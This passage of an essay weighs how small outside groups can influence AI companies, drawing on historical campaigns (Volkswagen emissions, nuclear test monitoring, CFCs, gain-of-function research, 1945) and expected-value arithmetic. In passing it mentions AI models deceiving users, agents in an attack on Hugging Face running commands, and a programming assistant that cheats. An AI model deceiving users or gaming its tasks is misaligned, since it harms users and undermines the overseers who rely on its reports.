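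Invited assessors gain some of an insider's knowledge without depending on the company for a salary, but they give up some of an outsider's freedom to speak. A group that hopes to be invited may be tempted to stop criticising the company. Most groups would lose more than they gained by doing this, because few will ever be invited and their public statements are useful only if they remain independent.

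### What a group with no contacts can do

Research is the most accessible of these routes. OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) to fine-tune GPT-4o, so training on 6,000 examples of about 300 tokens each would have cost roughly $45. Betley and colleagues were experienced researchers, but their central experiment needed no special help from OpenAI, and they found a weaker version of the effect in an openly available Chinese model. A group without contacts could do similar work if it has technical skill and if companies keep offering fine-tuning or others keep releasing open models. It could also write a test for dangerous abilities or comment on a Model Spec, though it cannot make a company read the result.

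Contacts mattered much more for safety frameworks. Beth Barnes, who founded ARC Evals, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had both worked at OpenAI. A stranger with the same proposal might never have got a meeting at Anthropic. A stranger today has a better starting point, because the frameworks are public and Ziosi and colleagues have listed many of the unsolved problems with them.

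Almost no outside group can assess an AI company from inside. The companies choose the organisations, and OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Groups usually get in by first becoming known for public work. SecureBio had produced a widely used test and done a pilot review before it began its current work for Anthropic, and Apollo Research got a desk at OpenAI about three years after its founding. These groups succeeded, however, and groups whose tests no company ever used are much harder to find.

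A group without access to a company can still help the assessors who have it. Apollo has six people and four months, so a well-documented lead from public records could save it weeks. An outsider can also compare what a company promised its assessors with what it gave them. Two months after Von Arx's group exposed the agents' use of the wiki, a national broadcaster asked her whether OpenAI's new terms were good enough.

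## Earlier small groups against powerful industries

The study that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating cost $69,387, about as much as Anthropic took in every 30 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The study's engineers had no access to Volkswagen and could not read its software. Campaigns over nuclear tests, spray cans, laboratory viruses and the atomic bomb began with similar disadvantages and had very different outcomes.

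### Three diesel cars in California

In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit that studies vehicle pollution, invited researchers to test diesel cars on American roads. Diesel cars in Europe gave off far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT hoped the cleaner American versions would show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, and was not looking for cheating. This background comes from the test team's slides, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team, at West Virginia University, had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and got little more than a third of it. Morgan (2015), in *West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago*, reports that the team had five members and gives a lower cost of $50,000.

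Between March and May 2013 the engineers drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW around Californian cities and hills with portable equipment that analysed the exhaust. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, let the team test both Volkswagens on rollers in its laboratory.

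Both Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, passed the laboratory test. The limit was 0.044 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and the Jetta emitted 0.022 and the Passat 0.016. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). A diesel BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither the instruments nor diesel engines in general could explain the Volkswagens' results.

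The cars' software detected laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on only then, which the engineers could not have known. They presented their figures at a workshop in March 2014, and officials at the Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars in December, but the regulators found that the repaired cars still polluted too much. The EPA then refused to certify the 2016 diesel models, so Volkswagen could not sell them. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the deception on 3 September 2015. The formal notice of violation followed two weeks later and covered about half a million cars, according to the ICCT. Volkswagen eventually paid about $20 billion in American settlements, compared with the $120,000 it paid in 1974 to settle an earlier American case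 over emissions defeat devices.

The regulators' power mattered at least as much as the measurement. Researchers in Europe had recorded high emissions on the road before 2012, and the national authorities that approved the cars had done little in response. When the same kind of evidence reached an agency that could keep cars off the market, it forced out Volkswagen's management.

An outsider can make a similar comparison with an AI model sold to the public, by giving it a well-known safety test and watching how it behaves in ordinary work. The method does not work for a model that the company uses only internally, because outsiders have no access to the model.

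### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. The Soviet Union would not accept the inspections the Americans wanted, and American governments kept citing verification as the main obstacle to a complete ban. In 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing unilaterally. That October the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised him, told an American colleague that foreigners could put seismometers (instruments that record ground vibrations) around the main Soviet test site.

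The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, took up the offer. Thomas Cochran, its senior scientist, proposed stations near the test sites of both countries, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May 1986. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, according to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million. That is roughly $7 million in today's money, a little less than METR's 2025 budget. The field teams were small, with two American seismologists at a time working alongside Soviet colleagues.

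The project probably survived because it started quickly. Members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, strongly opposed letting the Americans in, but the Americans were already taking measurements in July, participants recall in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025). Three stations were running by the end of August, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

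The seismologists' stations never recorded a Soviet nuclear test. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its government had the stations switched off around each explosion, and delays in restarting them kept them down about half the time. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the purpose was to show that instruments could catch a secret test under a ban. For that, the seismologists needed to know how quiet the ground was and how well the rock carried vibrations, which they could learn from earthquakes, industrial blasts and American tests in Nevada.

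The rock also bore on a serious accusation. The American government said that the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty that limited tests to 150 kilotons. It estimated the size of an explosion from its seismic magnitude, using a relation that in simplified notation is

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and a depends on the rock. Vibrations lose less strength under Kazakhstan than under Nevada. If that adds 0.35 to the magnitude and an analyst makes no allowance for it, her estimate of the yield will be too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and a legal test of 150 kilotons will look like one of about 440. American officials did make an allowance, but according to Cochran it was too small. His preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance. Official monitors at a Soviet test in 1988 put the question to rest, according to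 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

President Reagan's administration opposed a test ban and made the project difficult. It would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the planned American stations unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. Congress was more supportive. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, Representative Edward Markey showed the House the station's first recording, and the House voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for a year. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the measure that autumn.

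Congress first passed a lasting restriction on nuclear testing in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and President George H. W. Bush signed it reluctantly. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It is still not in force, because the United States, China and other states have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Even so, von Hippel and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that only India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested since 1996.

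It is hard to say how much of this the seismologists caused. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, credit the project with breaking the deadlock in the talks. But they both work at the institute that was NRDC's Soviet partner, and von Hippel and Cochran took part themselves. Gorbachev wanted a ban before NRDC arrived, and the end of the Cold War would have weakened the case for testing anyway. The clearest effect, though a narrow one, is that a charity started work inside the Soviet Union on verifying a ban, which officials had said for decades nobody could do there. Groups that want an agreement on AI chips could try something similar with the monitoring devices it would need, many of which are still untested.

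### Two chemists and the ozone layer

Mario Molina joined Sherwood Rowland's laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, in 1973 and set out to learn what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. The British scientist James Lovelock had found one of them in the air over the Atlantic, in amounts suggesting that nearly all of it ever made was still there. Molina and Rowland could find nothing in the lower atmosphere that would destroy CFCs. They concluded that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then attack ozone, which shields life on the ground from that light:

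Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react again, so one atom may destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. *Nature* published the argument in June 1974. The two men had an ordinary research grant and no campaign budget. They could not observe the reactions in the stratosphere, so they relied on laboratory measurements and the industry's production figures. They also calculated that CFCs would last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere, so damage would continue long after production stopped.

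DuPont, the largest CFC producer, called the theory unproven, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. Meanwhile, many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, Oregon banned them, and NRDC petitioned a federal agency to do the same. Manufacturers could switch to other, often cheaper propellants, and the federal government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

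Then progress stopped for seven years. No ready substitute existed for CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the scientific case against them seemed to be weakening. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone, but by 1984 its estimate was 2–4%.

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station was about 40% lower than in the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to end CFC use. Early in March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. By the end of that month, an international scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the northern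 hemisphere, and DuPont, which was well placed to sell substitutes, had announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

The Antarctic scientists had been measuring ozone since the 1950s and would have found the hole without Molina and Rowland. But governments would then have faced a frightening discovery with no known cause, and might have spent years looking for one. Molina and Rowland's theory identified the cause eleven years before the hole was found. It also led to changes in American spray cans while the evidence was still theoretical, as the evidence for AI catastrophe is now. The comparison makes AI campaigners' position look better than it is in one respect, because ozone was disappearing slowly enough for governments to act after they had seen the damage.

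### The pause on virus experiments

In 2012 two research teams published experiments in which they altered H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets. About half of the people known to have caught the natural virus had died. Supporters of such *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, said it would help the world prepare for a pandemic, but critics thought it might start one.

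Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, was one of the critics. He could not inspect the laboratories, so he and a co-author argued from the published record of infections among laboratory workers, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts. American high-security laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998^100) of at least one infection. If an infected worker had a 10% chance of starting a widespread outbreak, the programme would have about a 1.8% chance of causing one. Prominent virologists replied that he had misread the infection data and overstated the danger. Nobody could settle the dispute by measurement, because the pandemic they were arguing about had not happened.

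In July 2014 Lipsitch brought together the Cambridge Working Group, which had 18 members according to CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*. Its campaign was mainly a meeting and a two-paragraph statement, so it can't have needed much money. Some members wanted a moratorium, while others wanted only a careful weighing of risks and benefits. The statement leaned towards the second view, and hundreds of scientists signed it. A rival group, Scientists for Science, also collected hundreds of signatures. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, the rival group argued that the benefits of this research are often unexpected and slow to appear, which makes them hard to weigh against the risks.

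In the weeks before the meeting, government laboratories had possibly exposed dozens of staff to anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. News soon broke that one of the laboratories had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. One member told Undark that there was a "huge luck element" in the attention the group received. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced a pause in funding for selected experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

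The national policy came only three months after the statement, but the accidents would have put pressure on the White House anyway. The pause was also narrower than it sounded, because it applied only to federal money and a committee of managers at the institute that funded the work helped decide which projects it covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for more openness about such research, describes how the committee let experiments in Wuhan continue. Meanwhile, the pause held up influenza projects that officials later judged low-risk.

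In 2017, the American government replaced its pause on funding some gain-of-function research with case-by-case review by an anonymous committee. Covid-19 emerged two years later. Most scientists still think the virus spread naturally from animals, but several American agencies lean towards a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that virologists lost because they treated a political question as a technical one for specialists. By this account, their critics won mostly because the subject moved from expert committees into party politics.

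In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The permanent rules did not come out until July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding of research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be severe. An independent body must review borderline proposals and may check up to a quarter of each year's declarations by researchers that the rules do not apply to their work. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

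The policy still does not ban the research. It acknowledges that stopping all such work in the United States would need a new statute, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) reported no such law in its 17 November summary. Laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. Agencies have until mid-January to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension remains in force until the new reviews are running.

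Scientists disagree about the result as sharply as they did in 2014. The American Society for Microbiology said that the broad definitions would impede work on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of the experiments, calls that objection nonsense. He points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that most of the seven categories come from a 2004 expert report, which makes this another case of officials using a text written long before they wanted it.

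### The scientists of 1945

The physicists and chemists who tried to influence the use of the atomic bomb had helped to make it possible, so they knew far more about it than any outsider knows about AI. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, advised the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. It predicted that other countries would soon build their own bombs, and that a surprise attack would make an agreement to control them much harder to reach.

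Franck took the report to Washington on 11 June but could not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Within a week, four scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that they could see no demonstration likely to end the war and no acceptable alternative to military use. Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Seventy people at the laboratory signed the 17 July version of the petition. It went through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept it until 1 August. Truman probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

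The New Atlantis fairly calls it naive to have expected a wartime president to leave such a decision to a handful of scientists, but the scientists mostly asked for a hearing. Wartime secrecy left them no other way to get one, because they could not tell a newspaper, a member of Congress or the public that the bomb existed. They also disagreed among themselves. In a poll at the Chicago laboratory that July, the most popular option was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

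Many of the same people had more success after the war, when they could speak. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. Veterans of the project also founded the Federation of American Scientists. Forty years later, Velikhov offered its chairman, Frank von Hippel, access to the Soviet test site.

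### Which conditions the AI industry meets

| Case | Could outsiders measure the harm? | Who had the power to act? | Was there a substitute? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Yes, at the exhaust pipe | Two regulators, one of which could block sales | Yes, emission controls that worked | Under 3 years |
| Nuclear tests | Partly, from vibrations in the ground | The two governments, and Congress through its budget | Partly, computer models and non-nuclear experiments | 6 years to the American law, 10 to the treaty |
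| CFCs | Not until 1985 | American agencies, then governments by treaty | Soon for sprays, much later for refrigerators | 4 years to the spray ban, 13 to the treaty |
| Virus experiments | No, they could only estimate a risk | The government, as the main source of funds | Disputed | 3 months to a pause, 12 years to the present policy |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | No | The government that was building it | Disputed | Failed within 8 weeks |

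The AI industry meets the condition on measurement only for its products. Outsiders can show that a model on sale deceives its users, and after the attack on Hugging Face they could count the commands the agents had run. But they cannot measure a catastrophe before it happens, and in this AI resembles virology, where both sides could go on quoting estimates for years. A smaller disaster might provide evidence of harm, as the ozone hole did for CFCs, but only if it comes before the catastrophe and leaves enough time to respond.

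AI regulators exist, but their powers are weaker than the EPA's were. American states can fine a developer or take it to court after a violation, but none of the three state laws on catastrophic risk requires approval before a model goes on sale. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Both powers are hard to apply to research that a company keeps to itself.

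Whether a company has a substitute depends on what the group asks for. A company that learns to prevent its programming assistant from cheating can still sell the assistant, just as a hairspray maker could change the propellant and still sell hairspray. But it would have nothing comparable to offer its investors if it gave up building more capable models. This is a strong reason to expect small groups to win changes in method more often than a halt to that work.

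AI compares worst on speed. The Volkswagen case, the quickest lasting success in the table, took 34 months from the ICCT's request to the notice of violation. If the length of task that AI models can finish doubles every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, it grows about 29-fold in 34 months. By the time a regulator finished an inquiry of that length, the models it covered would be several generations old.

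Unlike the scientists of 1945, AI outsiders are free to publish. The employees who know most about the research are less free to do so.

### The campaigns nobody remembers

These cases are a poor guide to how often small groups succeed, because people remember the campaigns that worked. Most groups that failed left few records. The 1945 failure is remembered only because the atomic bomb is famous. Participants also wrote many of the accounts of the successes, and they have a strong motive to believe that their work mattered.

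Suppose that 200 small groups took on powerful industries, and that half of them could measure the industry's harm from outside. If eight of those succeeded, along with two of the others, being able to measure the harm would quadruple the success rate, but groups that could do so would still fail 92% of the time. Someone who studied only the ten successes would find that 80% had a measurement, and might conclude that measuring is the key to winning. Nobody knows the real figures, and they can't be worked out from the successes alone.

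The case of leaded petrol shows that expert warnings can fail. In 1925 Alice Hamilton of Harvard and other public-health researchers warned that lead from car exhausts would poison the public. They had expertise, doctors could already recognise lead poisoning, and engineers knew that alcohol could do the same job in an engine. But a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and leaded petrol for road cars stayed legal in the United States until 1996. Hamilton lacked a regulator with the power and the will to act on an uncertain danger. The long gap between the European measurements and the American notice to Volkswagen also suggests that outside groups need such a regulator.

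A better method is to choose the cases before knowing how they end. The statistical studies of lobbying did this and found that most attempts to change a policy achieve nothing for years. The historical cases still show how a group without access can get a result. They also refute the claim that this never happens, since one clear example is enough.

### If campaigners could not stop dangerous virology

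For some years, people who worry about AI have discussed a sceptical argument about campaigns to stop AI research. Experiments that make viruses more dangerous are frightening, easy to explain and of little commercial value. If campaigners could not get those banned, they should not expect to stop AI research, which enriches some of the world's richest companies. On this view, a sensible movement would try to ban the virus experiments first, and learn from that either how to succeed or that it cannot.

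One reply is that virology research was at least as hard to restrict as AI. The National Institutes of Health had funded and overseen the research for decades, and its leaders defended it, whereas AI had no such established agency to resist outsiders. This argument was more persuasive before the AI companies became large lobbyists. Federal funding also helped the campaigners, because a president could stop most of the American experiments by withholding grants, without asking Congress, but could not stop OpenAI that way.

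The riskiest virus experiments were hard to regulate even though few laboratories do them. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Undark that there are perhaps a dozen such laboratories in the world, a handful of them American. Officials struggled mainly to define the forbidden work. One team told Undark that it spent more than two years seeking approval to study mutations that already existed in nature, and was finally refused partly because so much time had passed. A rule on AI research would face the same difficulty, even if only a few companies can afford to train frontier models and a government would have few places to watch. Developers would describe a forbidden project as a permitted one.

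Rivalry between AI companies is a more promising difference from virology. A developer that has to follow a safety rule wants its competitors to follow it too, and OpenAI has asked California for stricter monitoring. Virologists competed for grants, but many defended one another when outsiders called their work unsafe.

The argument's premise is also out of date. Since 2025 the United States has refused to fund the experiments that the Cambridge Working Group objected to. This change came about through a pandemic that killed millions of people, a suspicion that research had caused it, and the election of a president who shared the suspicion. The executive order came eleven years after the group's statement, and privately funded work is still legal. That precedent is discouraging for someone who wants AI research to stop before a catastrophe. It is less discouraging for a group that wants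 companies to report, test and submit to audits, because three states have already passed laws that require some of this, without a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 happening first.

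## Calculating the difference, including the harm

For someone deciding how to use their money or career, a good test is whether the expected fall in risk from a group's work, minus any expected harm, is worth more than the same effort would achieve elsewhere. A change far too small to detect can pass this test. It is a better test than requiring a change that an observer would notice, such as a fall in the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%, which hardly any campaign would achieve.

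### A worked example

Multiplying estimates for each step from a group's effort to a lower risk gives the expected benefit, and the expected harm has to come off it:

relative reduction in risk = A × B × C × D − H

A is how much the group raises the chance that a legislature or company adopts a measure, and B is the chance that the companies then obey it. C is the share of the risk that the measure covers, and D is the fraction of that share it removes. H is the expected relative increase in risk from the group's mistakes.

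Suppose five people spend $2 million on a campaign for a law that makes companies submit their internal AI systems to audits. The figures are illustrative.

| Factor | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | The chance that the law passes rises from 30% to 32% |
| B | 0.5 | Companies obey it half the time |
| C | 0.4 | Internal systems account for 40% of the risk |
| D | 0.25 | Audits prevent a quarter of the catastrophes those systems would cause |

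The product is 0.001, a relative reduction of 0.1%. If the risk starts at 10%, it falls to 9.99%, an absolute reduction of 1 in 10,000. For a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, that comes to 800,000 expected lives saved. The group would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and saving everyone, and would otherwise make no difference to whether it happened.

At $2 million, each expected life saved costs $2.50. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one life from malaria, so $2 million would save about 400 people. If the campaign did no harm, it would match this by lowering the risk by 1 in 20 million, which is 2,000 times less than the illustrative benefit.

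If the campaign has a 1% chance of raising the risk by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, then H is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, which cancels the whole gain. With a 0.9% chance of the same mistake, the campaign saves 80,000 expected lives, and with a 1.1% chance it costs 80,000. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a tenth of a percentage point. Harm also needs fewer steps than benefit does. The law does good only if it passes and companies obey it, but the campaign can make enemies even if the bill fails in committee.

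The benefit is uncertain as well. If each of the four factors is twice its assumed value, the gain is 1 in 625, and if each is half, it is 1 in 160,000. Evidence on lobbying and inspections can narrow the estimates of the first two factors a little. The other two depend on what a catastrophe would look like, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Why the success rate is misleading

The first factor, A, is a difference between two probabilities, so a group's win rate is weak evidence of its size. A group that backs only popular bills might win nine campaigns out of ten and change nothing, because the same nine bills would have passed without it. Another group might lose 19 campaigns out of 20 and still have raised each bill's chance of passing from 1% to 5%. Its A would be 0.04, twice the figure in the example.

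Groups often change when a law passes rather than whether it passes. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over the next ten years and a law is certain to pass eventually. Passing it one year earlier delivers a tenth of the benefit of passing it now instead of never. A 20% chance of doing that is worth as much as a 2-percentage-point rise in the chance of having the law at all. Crediting the group with the entire law would overstate its effect tenfold, even if the group certainly caused the earlier date.

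### Dividing the credit

A group's *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the group had done nothing. Adding these effects together can overcount when several groups each take credit for the same law. Suppose technical experts draft the audit bill, a parents' group wins over one party and a trade union wins over the other, and the bill would have failed if any one of them had done nothing. Each group's counterfactual effect is then the entire law, so the total is three laws when only one passed.

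In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the credit. If the groups join the campaign one at a time, all the credit goes to the group whose arrival makes success possible. A group's *Shapley value* is its average credit over every order in which the groups could join. Three groups can join in six orders. If the bill needs all three to pass, each group joins last in two of the six orders and gets a third of the credit.

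The result changes if the bill needs the experts and only one of the other two groups. The experts then complete the campaign in the four orders where at least one other group joins before them.

| | Experts | Parents' group | Trade union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed: counterfactual effect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three needed: Shapley value | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Experts and either other group needed: counterfactual effect | 100% | 0% | 0% |
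| Experts and either other group needed: Shapley value | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Shapley values always add up to the whole, which makes them fairer for dividing credit, but they can be a bad guide to action. Suppose a law that needs all three groups is worth $900,000, and each group's work costs $400,000. A donor who could fund all three should decline, because the total cost is $1.2 million. If each group counts only its own counterfactual effect, it expects a $900,000 benefit for $400,000, and all three go ahead at a loss. But once two groups have finished, the third should do its part, even though its Shapley value of $300,000 is less than its cost.

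A group should therefore use its counterfactual effect when the other groups have already made their decisions, and compare total cost with total benefit when it can still decide jointly with them. The factor A in the example is a counterfactual effect. Adding up such figures from several groups' annual reports does not show what a movement achieved.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

The bed-net comparison counted only people alive today. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) also counts everyone who might live later, which makes reducing the risk far more valuable. It defines an *existential risk* as one that threatens humanity with early extinction or would permanently and drastically destroy its potential. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, the future holds at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering the chance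 of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth 100 million lives. By the same arithmetic, the gain of 1 in 10,000 in the worked example would be worth a trillion lives.

Bostrom proposed, as a rule of thumb, that anyone acting from impersonal concern for humankind should give priority to avoiding existential catastrophe, though he accepted that there are other moral aims. His calculation uses *expected value*, the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Critics object that this method lets a large enough imaginary benefit outweigh a real one. In the standard example, *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. You don't believe him, but he can raise the offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

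Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trades *fanaticism*. Kosonen illustrates it in *Tiny probabilities of great value* by comparing a charity that is certain to save one person with another that has a 10^-26 probability of saving 10^27 people. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so a person who maximises expected value chooses it and lets someone die, even though it will almost certainly save no one. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize.

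Rejecting fanaticism has awkward consequences too. Kosonen describes a devil who visits a woman with one year to live and offers her ten years with a probability of 0.999. She accepts. He then keeps making new offers, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every offer looks better than the last, but after 50,000 offers her chance of living is below 1 in 10^21. To avoid this, she has to reject at least one offer of ten times as many years at a slightly lower probability, or deny that a series of improvements leaves her better off. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that the alternatives are worse than fanaticism, partly because they can make a choice depend on remote events it cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

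A campaigner has to settle this dispute only if her own chance of making a difference is tiny. Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026) shows that this chance can be tiny even when the risk of catastrophe is high, so a high risk does not rule out a Pascal's mugging, as some people claim it does. Suppose God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that paying makes a difference is minute. Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to act on, since nearly anyone can reach a political leader or a company head through about four acquaintances. Those connections make influence possible, but they are little evidence of how often a message gets through.

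In the worked example, the relevant chance is 1 in 10,000. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists several proposed cut-offs below which a chance can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put his at 1 in 10,000, which was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. The chance in the example equals Buffon's cut-off and is well above the other two. If all four factors are half their supposed values, the chance drops to 1 in 160,000, which is below Condorcet's cut-off but still about 12 billion times Monton's.

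Ordinary practice also suggests that 1 in 10,000 is too large to ignore. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2022) estimates that the chance of an engine failure on a typical airline flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Pilots train for it repeatedly, and passengers are glad they do. He proposes that worries about Pascal's mugging should not apply to probabilities above one in a million.

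The result of applying any fixed cut-off also depends on how finely one divides the work. If the five campaigners contribute equally, each has only a 1-in-50,000 chance of making the difference, so someone using Buffon's cut-off would approve of the campaign but tell each campaigner to stay at home. Kosonen makes the same point with an asteroid heading for Earth. If many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, and each operator ignores chances that small, nobody fires and the asteroid destroys the planet, even though firing all the systems would probably have saved it.

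So the small size of the chance is not a good reason for the group to give up, though the lack of evidence for the estimate is a better one. Nobody has counted AI catastrophes the way airlines have counted engine failures, over many millions of flying hours. A reader of Lewis's essay suggested reserving the term "Pascalian" for probabilities that people have more or less made up and that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. C and D in the worked example nearly fit that description. A sceptic can reasonably shrink the whole estimate, perhaps a hundredfold, and the campaign would still do better than bed nets unless it also did harm.

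### Thorstad's corrections

Bostrom's estimate of a trillion lives is much more sensitive to its assumptions. His figure of 10^16 lives assumes that if humanity avoids a catastrophe now, it will keep avoiding them for a billion years, but Thorstad points out that the danger returns every century. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to fall below about two in a million. Many people who want to prevent extinction put this century's risk at 15–20%, around 100,000 times higher. The reduction in risk that Bostrom describes as tiny would therefore require an enormous reduction in every century, including distant ones that nobody alive can influence.

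His correction is easy to apply to the audit campaign. If every later century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect about four more centuries if it survives this one (0.8 / 0.2). With a steady population of 8 billion and lives of a hundred years, that means 32 billion future lives. A gain of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of surviving this century is then worth about 3.2 million future lives instead of a trillion. A high risk of extinction weakens Bostrom's case, because people saved from one catastrophe are likely to have descendants who die in the next.

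A published estimate put the cost of a $250 billion biosecurity programme at between $0.13 and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated it, assuming a 20% risk per century and counting only the reduction in this century's risk, and got between $250 and $1,000. Good global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. Thorstad also objects that such estimates ignore changes in population, which standard demographic models suggest could fall well below a billion.

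Defenders of the larger numbers reply that the danger may be temporary. If humanity survives the next century or two, it might become so secure that the risk stays close to zero. Even a 1% chance of this would restore 10^14 expected lives to the calculation. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, rejects Thorstad's conclusion and stresses how many people could have excellent lives in the future. Thorstad answers such replies by saying that a claim this strong needs extensive argument before anyone assigns it even a modest probability. The replies also bring back the problem of fanaticism, because they rely on multiplying a doubtful probability by a huge payoff.

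A small group can avoid most of this dispute. In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* (2025), a forum writer complains that the people Thorstad criticizes have mostly ignored him, but grants that AI safety might be worth its cost for people alive now. The 800,000 lives the audit campaign is expected to save all belong to people alive now, and none of Thorstad's three corrections applies to them.

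### The companies that worried people helped to start

The chance of harm is not hypothetical. People who feared advanced AI helped to found or fund three of the companies now building it.

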